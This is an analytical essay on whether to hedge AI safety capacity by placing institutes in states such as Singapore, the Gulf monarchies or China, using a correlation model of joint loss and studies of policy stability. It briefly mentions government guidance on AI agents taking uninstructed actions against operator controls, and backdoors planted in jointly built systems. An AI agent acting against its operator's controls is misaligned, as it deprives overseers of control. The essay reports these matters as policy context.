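# Placing AI safety capacity in non-democratic or differently aligned states as a political hedge

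## What is AI safety capacity, and what would it be hedged against?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, through misuse or through the behaviour of the systems themselves, and how to prevent it. The field is small, and most of its researchers, its funders and the companies whose models they study are in the United States and Britain. The two best-known government testing bodies report to the US and British governments. A change of government or policy in either country can therefore weaken much of the field at once. One response is to keep some of the work in another country as a hedge, so that a political shock at home does not destroy all of it. Another Western democracy would be the obvious choice. Singapore, the Gulf states and China are less obvious, and their attraction, if they have one, is that their politics do not change in step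 with those of Western democracies.

The hedger wants to protect AI safety capacity, meaning the people, organisations, money, computing power, model access and legal mandates that let someone study, test and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Some of these are easier to move to another country than others.

### What can cross a border

People are the scarcest part of AI safety capacity. They can move, but slowly, and only where they can get a visa and a job. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion article on Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the institute's technical staff "its most critical asset" and notes that it recruits leading specialists on less than private-sector pay. Something besides salary draws them, probably the access and the sense of purpose, and an office abroad would have to offer that too.

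A charity or a company can register a second office in another country, but a government body cannot, and the AI Security Institute is a directorate of a British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Other countries can still use its methods. Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models, is open source, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes already use it, including the American one.

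Funding also differs in how easily it can move between countries. A private foundation can fund work in Singapore as easily as in Oxford, within the limits of tax and sanctions law, while public money stays in the country whose legislature approved it.

American companies design the most capable AI chips, and the US government licenses their export. The Department of Commerce, for example, authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Researchers abroad can instead rent chips remotely, but usually from an American company.

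Model access is the most fragile part of safety capacity. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of the GPT and Claude models, decide who may test a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) before its public release, but their government can overrule them. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A similar rule would apply to a safety group abroad and shut out every local colleague it hired. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough chips can run and study those models anywhere. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, matched the cyber abilities of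 closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A group cut off from the American companies could therefore still do a good deal of research, a few months behind, but it could not warn anyone about a closed model before its release.

A legal mandate cannot move between states, since each state writes its own. The home jurisdictions, where the capacity now sits, have less of a mandate to lose than one might expect. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, and depends on the companies' goodwill. In Washington, a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre had rested on executive decisions, which is why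 a commerce secretary could remake it by announcement.

### What happened in London and Washington

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, work more closely with defence scientists, and no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech.

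Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been its focus from the start. Both had reasons to play down the break, but what followed largely supports them. Ten days later, Kyle told MPs in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In November 2026 the institute was still working on these risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems.

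Funding for the British institute also continued after this change of prime minister. Burnham took office that July, and his government's autumn budget set aside a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept much of the institute's remit. The centre would stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It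 would also assess rival countries' systems for hidden backdoors. Its new duties, however, were to act as industry's main point of contact in government, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international standards.

Observers read this in opposite ways. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented it as the old core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The remit supports both readings, since the testing stayed but its declared purpose changed.

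Events in 2026 damaged the US centre more than its earlier renaming had. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre had no permanent head. A director hired in April was fired within days, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Two former officials told Burke anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials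 to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior officials were about to move there.

Some of Burke's sources feared that findings would be softened to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. The centre still published some work. On 16 October it issued guidance with two security agencies on what to do when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind. The centre would hardly have written it if it had given up on loss of control, but the public can no longer see its test results.

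A political shock is usually defined as an event that closes, defunds or redirects safety capacity. As of late 2026, neither body had been closed. The American one, whose budget was small to begin with, had been redirected and had lost staff, and anyone hedging against outright closure is extrapolating from that.

The episode most directly relevant to the hedge took place between the United States and Britain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, cites a senior American official who said Washington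 wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Access returned after 17 days, following lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

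From an American point of view, Britain is already a second location for AI safety capacity, and it is better funded than the first. It is also a close ally with an elected government. A decision in Washington still affected the work in London because both places depended on the same American models. This shared dependence is called common exposure, and the next section shows how to calculate how much it weakens a hedge.

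### Which states, and different in what way

"Differently aligned" can describe a state's foreign policy or its political values, and a state can differ in one without differing in the other. The Gulf monarchies buy American chips and host American forces, but their rulers inherit power. Singapore works closely with the American military but refuses to choose between Washington and Beijing. China differs from the Western allies in both foreign policy and political values. In AI research, "alignment" also means getting a model to pursue what its makers or users intend, but that meaning does not apply here.

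The difference in values matters to the home governments. When Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries in November 2026, he also said that AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Most of the candidate states for a hedge do not meet that condition.

Three organisations publish the most widely used yearly ratings of political systems. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts states into four types using the judgements of several thousand country experts. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the group that owns *The Economist*, averages five measures, including political culture and how well the government functions.

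V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit all put the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China in their bottom categories for 2024 ("closed autocracy", "Not Free" and "authoritarian", respectively). But the Gulf states are hereditary monarchies and China is ruled by a single party, so a hedger who cares about succession and policy change should distinguish between them.

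Raters disagree about how democratic Singapore is. For 2024, V-Dem called it an electoral autocracy, a state whose multiparty elections are not sufficiently free and fair. Freedom House rated it "Partly Free", and the Economist Intelligence Unit called it a "flawed democracy". They disagree partly because they measure different things. A rating that rewards competent government will place Singapore higher than one that concentrates on electoral competition. Singapore is also hard to classify. It counts its votes honestly and opposition members sit in its parliament, but the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and has won every general election since independence, most recently in May 2025. Critics point to defamation suits against opponents, a compliant press and constituency rules that favour a large party. If a non-democratic state is one whose rulers cannot in practice be voted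 out, elections have not yet shown whether Singapore is one.

### Three ways to build the hedge

An American or British organisation could hedge by opening a branch in, say, Singapore, under its own name and management. It would control the branch's agenda and could share its existing relationships with AI companies. But the branch's dependence on its parent would make it a weak hedge, because a shock that froze the parent's funds or ended its model access would affect the branch too.

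Funding a local body, such as a university centre or an independent institute with its own board, removes some of those ties. If it has several years of funding in reserve, it can keep operating after its donor is gone. But the donor gives up control over what the body studies, and the body has no foreign head office to appeal to when its own government pressures it.

The remaining course is to support a state's own institute by lending it staff, sharing test methods or running joint evaluations. Only this route gives the work a legal mandate and official standing with companies, which no outsider can create. It also gives the hedger the least influence, since the institute serves the host government and will change when that government does. Britain already does something similar. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, and Burnham's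 offer would extend the practice. His stated aim is safer frontier models everywhere, but the help also spreads expertise beyond London. The sections on [Singapore](#), the Gulf and China cover whether any candidate has an institute worth supporting.

The arguments for and against such a hedge draw on literatures that developed separately. Political scientists study whether autocracies keep their policies longer than democracies do. Export control specialists track chips, and scholars of academic freedom study what researchers may publish. People in AI safety debate strategy on two online forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, including where to build hubs and how far to work with Chinese researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different response to the same shock. They want the British institute to rely less on pre-release access, help build a domestic industry of firms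 that test AI systems, and lead research on hard technical problems such as verifying developers' claims. They think the institute benefits from belonging to neither AI superpower. If they are right, a middle-sized democracy can absorb much of the risk by changing what it does at home, and candidate states abroad must also be better options than those domestic changes.

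## When does a second location lower the risk of losing everything?

A second location protects AI safety capacity only if it tends to survive the events that destroy the first. Investors face the same problem with shares. In *Portfolio Selection*, the standard treatment of that problem, Markowitz (1952) observed that an investor who owns shares in sixty railways is less diversified than one who spreads the same money over railways, utilities, mines and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) added that a portfolio's returns will swing widely when its holdings move together strongly, however many there are.

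AI safety capacity spread across Western democracies may be exposed to the same risks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes these countries changing course together. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", although two years earlier the group had produced a code of conduct largely about risk. Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration's influence on its allies. But France had turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, well before Trump's return, when it had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. So democracies can move together because one of them leads, or because the same commercial pressure acts on all of them. Most of Kraus's evidence, though, consists of statements, summits and institute names, which change more easily than budgets. The British institute's funding has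 since grown while the American centre has lost staff, so the two countries are probably less likely to lose capacity together than to change their public positions together.

### The chance of losing both

Let p be the chance of losing the capacity at home over some period, say ten years, and q the chance of losing the capacity in the second country over the same period. The correlation between the two losses is ρ. It is 0 when a loss in one country has no bearing on the chance of a loss in the other, and positive when the losses tend to come together. The chance of losing both is then

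P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If the two losses are independent, the chance of both is pq. The rest of the formula corrects for dependence. An event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so the correction is the covariance of the two losses, which Markowitz told investors to keep small. Lenders use this formula for the chance that two borrowers both default, and Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation* rearranges it to find ρ from an estimate of the joint chance.

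The probabilities of the two losses limit the values ρ can take, because a double loss cannot be more likely than the less likely of the two losses, and its probability cannot fall below zero. In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) find that for two events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, ρ must lie between −0.327 and 0.763. If home has p = 0.2 and the backup has q = 0.3, a correlation of about 0.76 therefore means that the backup never survives a loss at home. A correlation of 0.5, which sounds moderate, means that the backup is also lost in about 76% of those cases.

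### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of loss at home is p = 0.2, and that a second democracy is equally risky (q = 0.2) and closely tied to home (ρ = 0.5). By the formula, the chance of losing everything is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, compared with 0.2 with no backup. The backup therefore survives in 40% of the cases where home is lost (1 − 0.12/0.2).

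Now suppose that a non-democracy is riskier on its own, with q = 0.3, but that its politics have little to do with those at home, so ρ = 0.1. The chance of losing both locations is 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.183, or about 0.078. The backup then survives about 61% of the losses at home, which makes the riskier country the better backup.

Correlations are easier to judge as conditional probabilities. In the example, a loss at home raises the democracy's chance of loss from 20% to 60%, and the non-democracy's from 30% to 39%. A hedger can ask whether 39% is believable for, say, a centre in the Gulf that runs on American chips. If the figure is really 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, the two backups are equally good. Above that correlation, the democracy is the better backup.

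One shared dependence can be enough to remove the non-democratic backup's advantage. Suppose that a single American decision, such as ending chip exports, would disable both home and the backup, that the two otherwise fail independently, and that their total risks remain 0.2 and 0.3. If the decision has a 5% chance, ρ is about 0.16. If it has a 10% chance, ρ is about 0.34 and the advantage is gone. The non-democracy therefore stops being the better backup once about half of the risk at home comes from events that would also disable the backup.

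Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that AI safety organisations are so alike, and so closely tied to one another, that they share political and reputational risks. A scandal at one American group could then drive donors away from a centre in Singapore, whoever governs Singapore.

The table changes one number at a time. Its last column gives the usable share the non-democratic backup needs to match the democratic one, which the next part explains.

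| Change | Democracy survives a loss at home | Non-democracy survives a loss at home | Usable share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 61% | 0.66 |
| Home safer (p = 0.1) | 20% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Home riskier (p = 0.4) | 56% | 64% | 0.86 |
| Non-democracy riskier (q = 0.4) | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Non-democracy more tied to home (ρ = 0.3) | 40% | 43% | 0.94 |
| Democracy less tied to home (ρ = 0.3) | 56% | 61% | 0.92 |
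| Democracy safer (q = 0.1) | 60% | 61% | 0.99 |

The non-democracy is the better backup until its own chance of loss reaches 0.5, if its correlation with home stays at 0.1. How risky these states really are depends on how steady their policies are, which this calculation can't determine. The last two rows matter as much for the decision. A democracy whose correlation with home is below about 0.24 is the better backup even at its original risk of 0.2, and one that is half as risky is nearly as good as the non-democracy even if its correlation is unchanged. The hedger should therefore compare a non-democracy with the best available democracy, which may not be the one with the closest ties to Washington.

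Nobody knows ρ to one decimal place, but Miralles-Dolz and colleagues show how to work with a range. The chance of a double loss never falls as ρ rises, so the formula need only be run at the lowest and highest plausible values. If the non-democracy's ρ could be anything from 0 to 0.4, its survival rate lies between 33% and 70%. If its q could also be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, the range widens to between 21% and 80%. The democracy's 40% falls inside both ranges, so the formula cannot rank the two locations when the inputs are this uncertain. Markowitz wanted investors to start from past returns and then correct the estimates by judgement. Someone hedging safety capacity has almost no record to start from and must rely on judgement for nearly everything.

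### Surviving and being usable

A centre can survive as an organisation and still be of little use, so the hedger has to multiply its survival rate by its usable capacity, the share of what survives that can still do honest safety work and share the results. A fully usable democratic backup scores 0.40. The non-democratic backup scores 0.61 times its usable share, so it scores higher only if that share is more than 0.40/0.61, or about two thirds. A centre whose host government forbade it to publish on half of its subjects would fall short, and how often that happens depends on the freedom of research in each country.

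The democratic backup may not be fully usable either, as the British institute found when it had to do without a new Anthropic model. Only the ratio of the two backups' usable shares matters, so if the democracy's share is 0.9, the non-democracy's needs to be about 0.59.

The calculation should use the usable share after a loss at home, which may be much lower than the usable share on an ordinary day. A foreign centre that depends on American model access might do excellent work for years and then lose that access through the same decision that closed its parent. The hedger can count this risk as a higher ρ or a lower usable share, but not both.

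### When the backup does harm

A backup can also cause harm that would not otherwise occur. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that some safety techniques also make models more capable, that tests for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge involve secrets that could leak, and that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built systems.

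If the non-democratic backup has a usable share of 0.8, it scores 0.49 and beats the democracy. A 20% chance that someone misuses the capacity and does as much damage as the capacity is worth reduces the 0.8 to 0.6. The score then falls to about 0.37, and the democracy is the better backup. With these numbers, the non-democratic backup remains the better choice if the chance of such misuse is at most 14%, or 7% if the damage would be twice as great.

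That calculation favors the non-democratic backup, because it counts misuse only when home has failed and the backup has survived, while a leak can happen in any year. Over the whole period, the chance that home fails and the non-democratic backup survives is about 0.12. At a usable share of 0.8, that backup is worth about 0.097 of the capacity's value, compared with 0.08 for the democratic one. If misuse can happen whether or not home fails, a chance of less than 2% is enough to cancel that advantage, and a chance of about 10% makes the non-democratic backup worse than none, unless its everyday work makes up for the damage.

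Nuclear security researchers have debated a similar question, whether adding guards makes a plant safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards might make nuclear plants less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one error can defeat every layer of protection, guards may slacken because they rely on one another, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple guard force supported two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, and that adding more could still bring a substantial benefit.

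The same reasoning applies if a backup abroad makes it easier for a government to cut its own institute, which would raise p. In the example, however, p would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.59 before losing everything became more likely than with no backup. This supports Bunn, although any increase in p is harmful even if the backup survives.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats loss as all or nothing, but the American centre shrank and changed direction without closing. A hedger can instead define loss as crossing a threshold, such as the departure of half the technical staff, and estimate p and q for that.

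The formula also applies only to two locations. With three or more, the chance of losing everything depends on more than the correlations between pairs. *The limitations of using correlation in default prediction* illustrates this with a portfolio of eleven bonds. A simpler example has three events: if two fair coins are tossed, the first shows heads, the second shows heads, or the two match. Every pair of these events is uncorrelated, yet all three happen together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent events with the same probabilities would. Someone with centres in London, Singapore and Abu Dhabi therefore has to ask directly what could close all three.

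The example also leaves out cost. Kraus puts the first funding for the British body at £100 million. Australia has committed A$29.9 million to its own, according to the blog hey.paris. In the example, home fails and the backup survives in 12% of cases if the backup is in a non-democratic state, and in 8% if it is in a democratic one. To justify its cost purely as insurance, a non-democratic backup would have to be worth more than eight times that cost when it was needed, and a democratic one more than twelve times.

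The formula also assumes that the hedger adds capacity abroad without taking any from home, but specialists are scarce and some would have to move. If a quarter of home capacity moves to the non-democracy, average surviving capacity falls from 0.80 of the total to 0.775 because the new location is riskier, and to 0.74 if only 0.8 of the capacity there is usable. The hedger accepts a lower average for a smaller chance of having nothing, the same trade-off that Markowitz described between expected return and variance. This is worthwhile if the first few capable testers matter far more than the last few, but not if a team that has lost a quarter of its members can no longer do its job.

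Finally, home keeps working in 80% of cases, and the formula leaves out the value of what the second location does in the meantime. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a LessWrong post, argues that new hubs draw in mid-career people who cannot move to an existing one. A centre that recruits such people adds to the field from its first year, wherever it is, and could be worth its cost even as a mediocre hedge.

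## Is policy steadier in states without competitive elections?

A backup in a non-democratic state is worth more if that state's policies rarely change, and some people expect them to be steady. A ruler who cannot lose an election need not show results before the next one, and no rival takes office every few years with a mandate to undo the last government's work. The economist Amartya Sen used the name "Lee thesis", after Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, for a broader version of this claim, that leaders free of electoral pressure can make sacrifices now for benefits much later. The opposite argument is that policy is less steady in such states, because a ruler whom nobody can stop from starting a programme can end it just as freely.

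### Whose agreement a change needs

Political scientists often approach the question through veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change of policy. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argued that change is harder when there are more of these players, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members of each one (a party's legislators, for example) agree more closely among themselves. In the United States the president, the House and the Senate can each block a law. A British-style parliament with one governing party has a single veto player, and so does a system that one party dominates, so Britain and Singapore look much alike on this theory.

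Tsebelis's theory predicts how far policy can move, not how often it will. A single veto player who wants the same thing for thirty years will keep the same policy for thirty years. The Lee thesis is therefore compatible with the theory, but it needs the extra assumption that the ruler's preferences do not change.

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, turned the idea into an index of political constraints for up to 157 countries. He treats policy as a point on a line from 0 to 1, on which the executive, the legislature and the existing policy each have a random position. A country's score is one minus the average share of the line to which all the veto players would agree to move. An unchecked ruler can move policy anywhere, so the score is 0. With an executive and one independent chamber, the existing policy lies between their two positions in two of the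 six orderings. Any move would make one of them worse off, so the score is 1. In the other four, both want to move policy in the same direction and would agree to about half of the line, so the score is 1/2. The country's score is the average over the six orderings, which is 2/3.

Henisz then adjusts for party control. A chamber held entirely by the ruler's party adds nothing to the score, which rises from 0 towards 2/3 as other parties take more seats. In Singapore's May 2025 election, the People's Action Party won 87 of the 97 elected seats, which gives a score of about 0.12 by this method. Britain's House of Commons after the 2024 election scores about 0.37. China and Saudi Arabia score 0 because neither has a legislature that can block the leadership.

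These figures leave out the courts, as does the later version of the index described in QoG's *Political Constraints Index III*. Henisz's original version counts an independent judiciary as another veto player. If Singapore's courts qualify, its score rises from 0.12 to about 0.69, close to the 0.73 that Henisz gave New Zealand for 1990. Singapore's score therefore depends almost entirely on whether its judges would stand up to the government, and the index takes the answer to that question as given.

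Henisz gives the unchecked ruler the lowest score because that ruler may change their mind, or a successor may want something different. He accepts that some autocracies are stable and plan far ahead, while some democracies swing between parties with opposed programmes. He also accepts that checks can lock in bad policies, citing German labour law and Brazilian public finances.

Veto players protect only the decisions that need their consent. Henisz gave the United States 0.83 for 1990, one of the higher scores, yet no law stopped a commerce secretary from remaking the American AI safety institute. A country's general score is therefore a poor guide to the stability of a safety institute unless a law or a multi-year budget protects the institute. This applies to a backup in Tokyo as much as to one in Singapore.

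### What the cross-country studies found

Economists have tested the two arguments mostly with growth figures. Rodrik (2000), in *Institutions for High-Quality Growth*, examined how year-to-year variation in growth related to Freedom House scores in 101 countries over 1960–89, controlling for income, population, region and exposure to foreign shocks. Moving from complete autocracy to complete democracy was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the standard deviation of GDP growth, 2.3 points for consumption and 4.4 for investment. A state halfway along the scale, roughly where Freedom House puts Singapore today, would see about half that reduction.

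Over the long run, autocracies grew about as fast as democracies on average, but their growth varied far more. Rodrik found about twice as much variation, relative to the average, among 48 autocracies as among 45 democracies. The gap narrowed but remained after he controlled for initial income, schooling and region. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that the best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. Economists call this the "autocratic gamble". It is less worrying for a hedger, who can choose which autocracy to use. Singapore, for example, was among the strong performers.

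Steady countries may find it easier to become and stay democratic, in which case democracy would get credit for steadiness it did not cause. Researchers try to address this with instruments, which are factors that made countries more or less democratic but should have no other effect on volatility. *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development* (Mobarak, 2005) used whether a country is mostly Muslim as an instrument, estimated growth and its volatility together, and called the link between democracy and stability robust. However, many mostly Muslim countries export oil, and oil prices swing regardless of who governs. The model partly answers this objection by also estimating the effect of how diversified each economy is.

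*Electing for stability*, by Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, estimates democracy's effect on the volatility of output in each decade from 1960 to 2019, using 98 to 151 countries per decade. Democracy lowered volatility by 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations. The paper also used an instrument for democracy: how long a population's ancestors had lived under the medieval Church, whose marriage rules broke up clans and so, on one theory, made room for participatory government. Those estimates also showed democracy lowering volatility. Without the rich countries, the estimates kept their sign but were weaker, and those based on the Church were statistically significant only for the 1980s and 1990s.

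That study counted a country as a democracy only if it remained one for the whole decade, and put every other country in the comparison group. A state that went from elections to a coup and back is therefore grouped with Singapore and China. Dutt and Mitra (2008) found that switches between dictatorship and democracy make both fiscal and trade policy more volatile. Some of the instability that the study attributes to autocracy therefore probably comes from changes of regime, which settled autocracies have so far avoided.

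*Income, democracy and output growth volatility revisited* reports that economic development promotes democracy and steadier output only if the economy diversifies along the way. A diversified autocracy might then be nearly as steady as a diversified democracy. This would apply more to Singapore than to the Gulf states, whose economies still depend heavily on oil and gas.

Dutt and Mobarak (2016) measured policy directly rather than through growth. They tracked how much each country's fiscal and trade policies varied over time and found, using several statistical designs, that these policies varied less in democracies. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Does Democracy Help or Hinder Growth?*, Dutt attributed this to the number of people involved, since a committee voting on uncertain options chooses extreme ones less often than a single leader does. In *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*,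 Henisz (2004) examined nine types of fiscal policy and found that checks and balances steady government spending and revenue. Of all these studies, his is the most relevant to a publicly funded institute.

Democracies do not all share this advantage equally. *Electoral institutions and growth volatility* argues that governments in majoritarian systems, where the winner in each district takes the seat, change spending more sharply than governments in proportional systems. The United States and Britain are both majoritarian. Someone who wants a steady democracy as a backup might therefore consider the Netherlands or the Nordic countries before another majoritarian country.

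The Lee thesis concerns farsightedness as well as steadiness. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tests this by combining indicators such as the priority governments give to health, education and other public goods into a measure of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries. Democracies scored higher by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation in every decade from the 1960s on. Whatever the threshold, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies meets it. But Singapore was among the highest scorers outside the OECD, together with Taiwan, Uruguay and Mauritius. The paper attributes fast growth under autocrats mainly to the rulers' own interest, so a hedger should ask what the host government gains from a safety centre.

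### When the leader changes

Autocrats also leave office, and the programmes they favoured may end when they do. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that states were more likely to break a military alliance after a new leader came to power with a different base of support, and that the effect was much stronger in non-democracies (*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, 2009). The risk is lower when a successor relies on the same groups as the predecessor, as in every handover in Singapore so far, because the same party has organised them all.

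Hereditary rule could be steadier still, since a king has reason to care about what his heir will inherit. In research reviewed by Millemaci et al., growth is higher under hereditary leaders, but only where they face few constraints, and such leaders make up just 6.4% of the sample. The review also cites evidence that growth worsens as autocrats age. A hereditary ruler can also change his heir, as King Salman of Saudi Arabia did in June 2017 when he removed his nephew as crown prince and appointed his son Mohammed.

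### From growth to a research programme

None of these studies tracks research institutes, and GDP is a distant proxy for what happens to an AI safety centre. Droughts, oil prices and foreign recessions change GDP without affecting laboratories, and a government can close a laboratory in a year of steady growth. A safety centre also costs too little for its closure to show up in fiscal statistics. The data show how regimes behave on average over decades, while the hedger is considering four or five unusual states. They also don't show whether a country's policy reversals coincide with reversals in Washington or London, and the correlation between the hedger's losses depends on this.

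The studies find that democracies change taxes, spending and trade rules less than autocracies do, and nothing suggests that small research programmes in autocracies are exempt from this pattern. Anyone who expects a particular autocracy to be steadier therefore has to show it from that state's record.

### Singapore's record, and China's

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore under four prime ministers, most recently Lawrence Wong, who took office in May 2024. The state has planned its research in five-year cycles since 1991, a continuity that few democracies can match. But the party has changed course within its programmes. In 2010 the government tied more of its biomedical research money to industrial use, and several prominent foreign scientists it had recruited soon left.

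The National University of Singapore announced in August 2021 that it would close Yale-NUS College, the liberal arts college it had opened with Yale eight years earlier. Yale's leaders said they would have preferred to continue, but the agreement allowed either side to withdraw in 2025. NUS let enrolled students finish their degrees. The closure was orderly, with four years' notice, and far gentler than what happened to the American safety centre in 2026, but it still shows that a foreign partner has little say once the host's priorities change.

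China can keep a programme going for decades as well. Beijing approved its lunar exploration programme in 2004 under Hu Jintao, and in June 2024, under Xi Jinping, a Chinese probe brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. Its treatment of technology companies has been less steady. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Jack Ma's payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April, and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. That July the government barred companies that tutor children in core school subjects from making a profit, which wiped out most of the industry. In February 2025 Xi shook hands with Ma at a meeting meant to reassure private business.

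The end of zero-Covid was faster still. For almost three years China had used lockdowns, mass testing and central quarantine to suppress the virus, and Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022, where he secured a third term as leader. Protests broke out in several cities in late November. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls, while many old people still lacked booster doses. Xi led the country before and after both reversals. This fits veto-player theory well, since the leadership could keep an unpopular policy longer than most elected governments would have dared and then abandon it within weeks.

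The lunar programme gave China's leadership prestige and capability with few political drawbacks, whereas the internet companies affected by the reversals had become rival centres of influence. A safety institute in China would be secure for as long as the leadership believed it served their goals and did not see it as a rival.

### Saudi Arabia and the students in Canada

Saudi Arabia offers the closest parallel to a hedge, because its scholarship programme crossed a border. King Abdullah founded the large programme in 2005 to send students abroad, and thousands were in Canada by 2018. That August, the Canadian foreign ministry publicly called for the release of detained women's rights activists. Within days, the Saudi government expelled the Canadian ambassador, froze new trade and investment, and ordered its students to leave, many of them partway through a degree. It later let medical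 trainees stay until they found places elsewhere. The two countries did not restore full diplomatic relations until 2023.

The scholarship scheme survived, and Saudi students went to universities in other countries, but the partnership with Canada ended. Even if the kingdom remained interested in AI, a centre in Riyadh that depended on American or British money and staff would be as vulnerable as the Canadian universities were to a diplomatic quarrel, which a single critical statement by a Western minister might start.

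### Seoul and Tokyo

South Korea, a democracy outside the West, opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024. Six days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly voted the decree down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in June voters elected Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party.

South Korea's AI safety institute was a week old when the political crisis began, and it survived. On 26 December 2024, with the president suspended, the Assembly adopted the AI Basic Act, which gives the institute a legal basis. The act took effect in January 2026 under a new government that leaned towards industry and postponed fines for at least a year. The events of 2024–25 fit Rodrik's argument that South Korea came through the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s better than Indonesia partly because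 elections moved power smoothly from discredited politicians to new ones.

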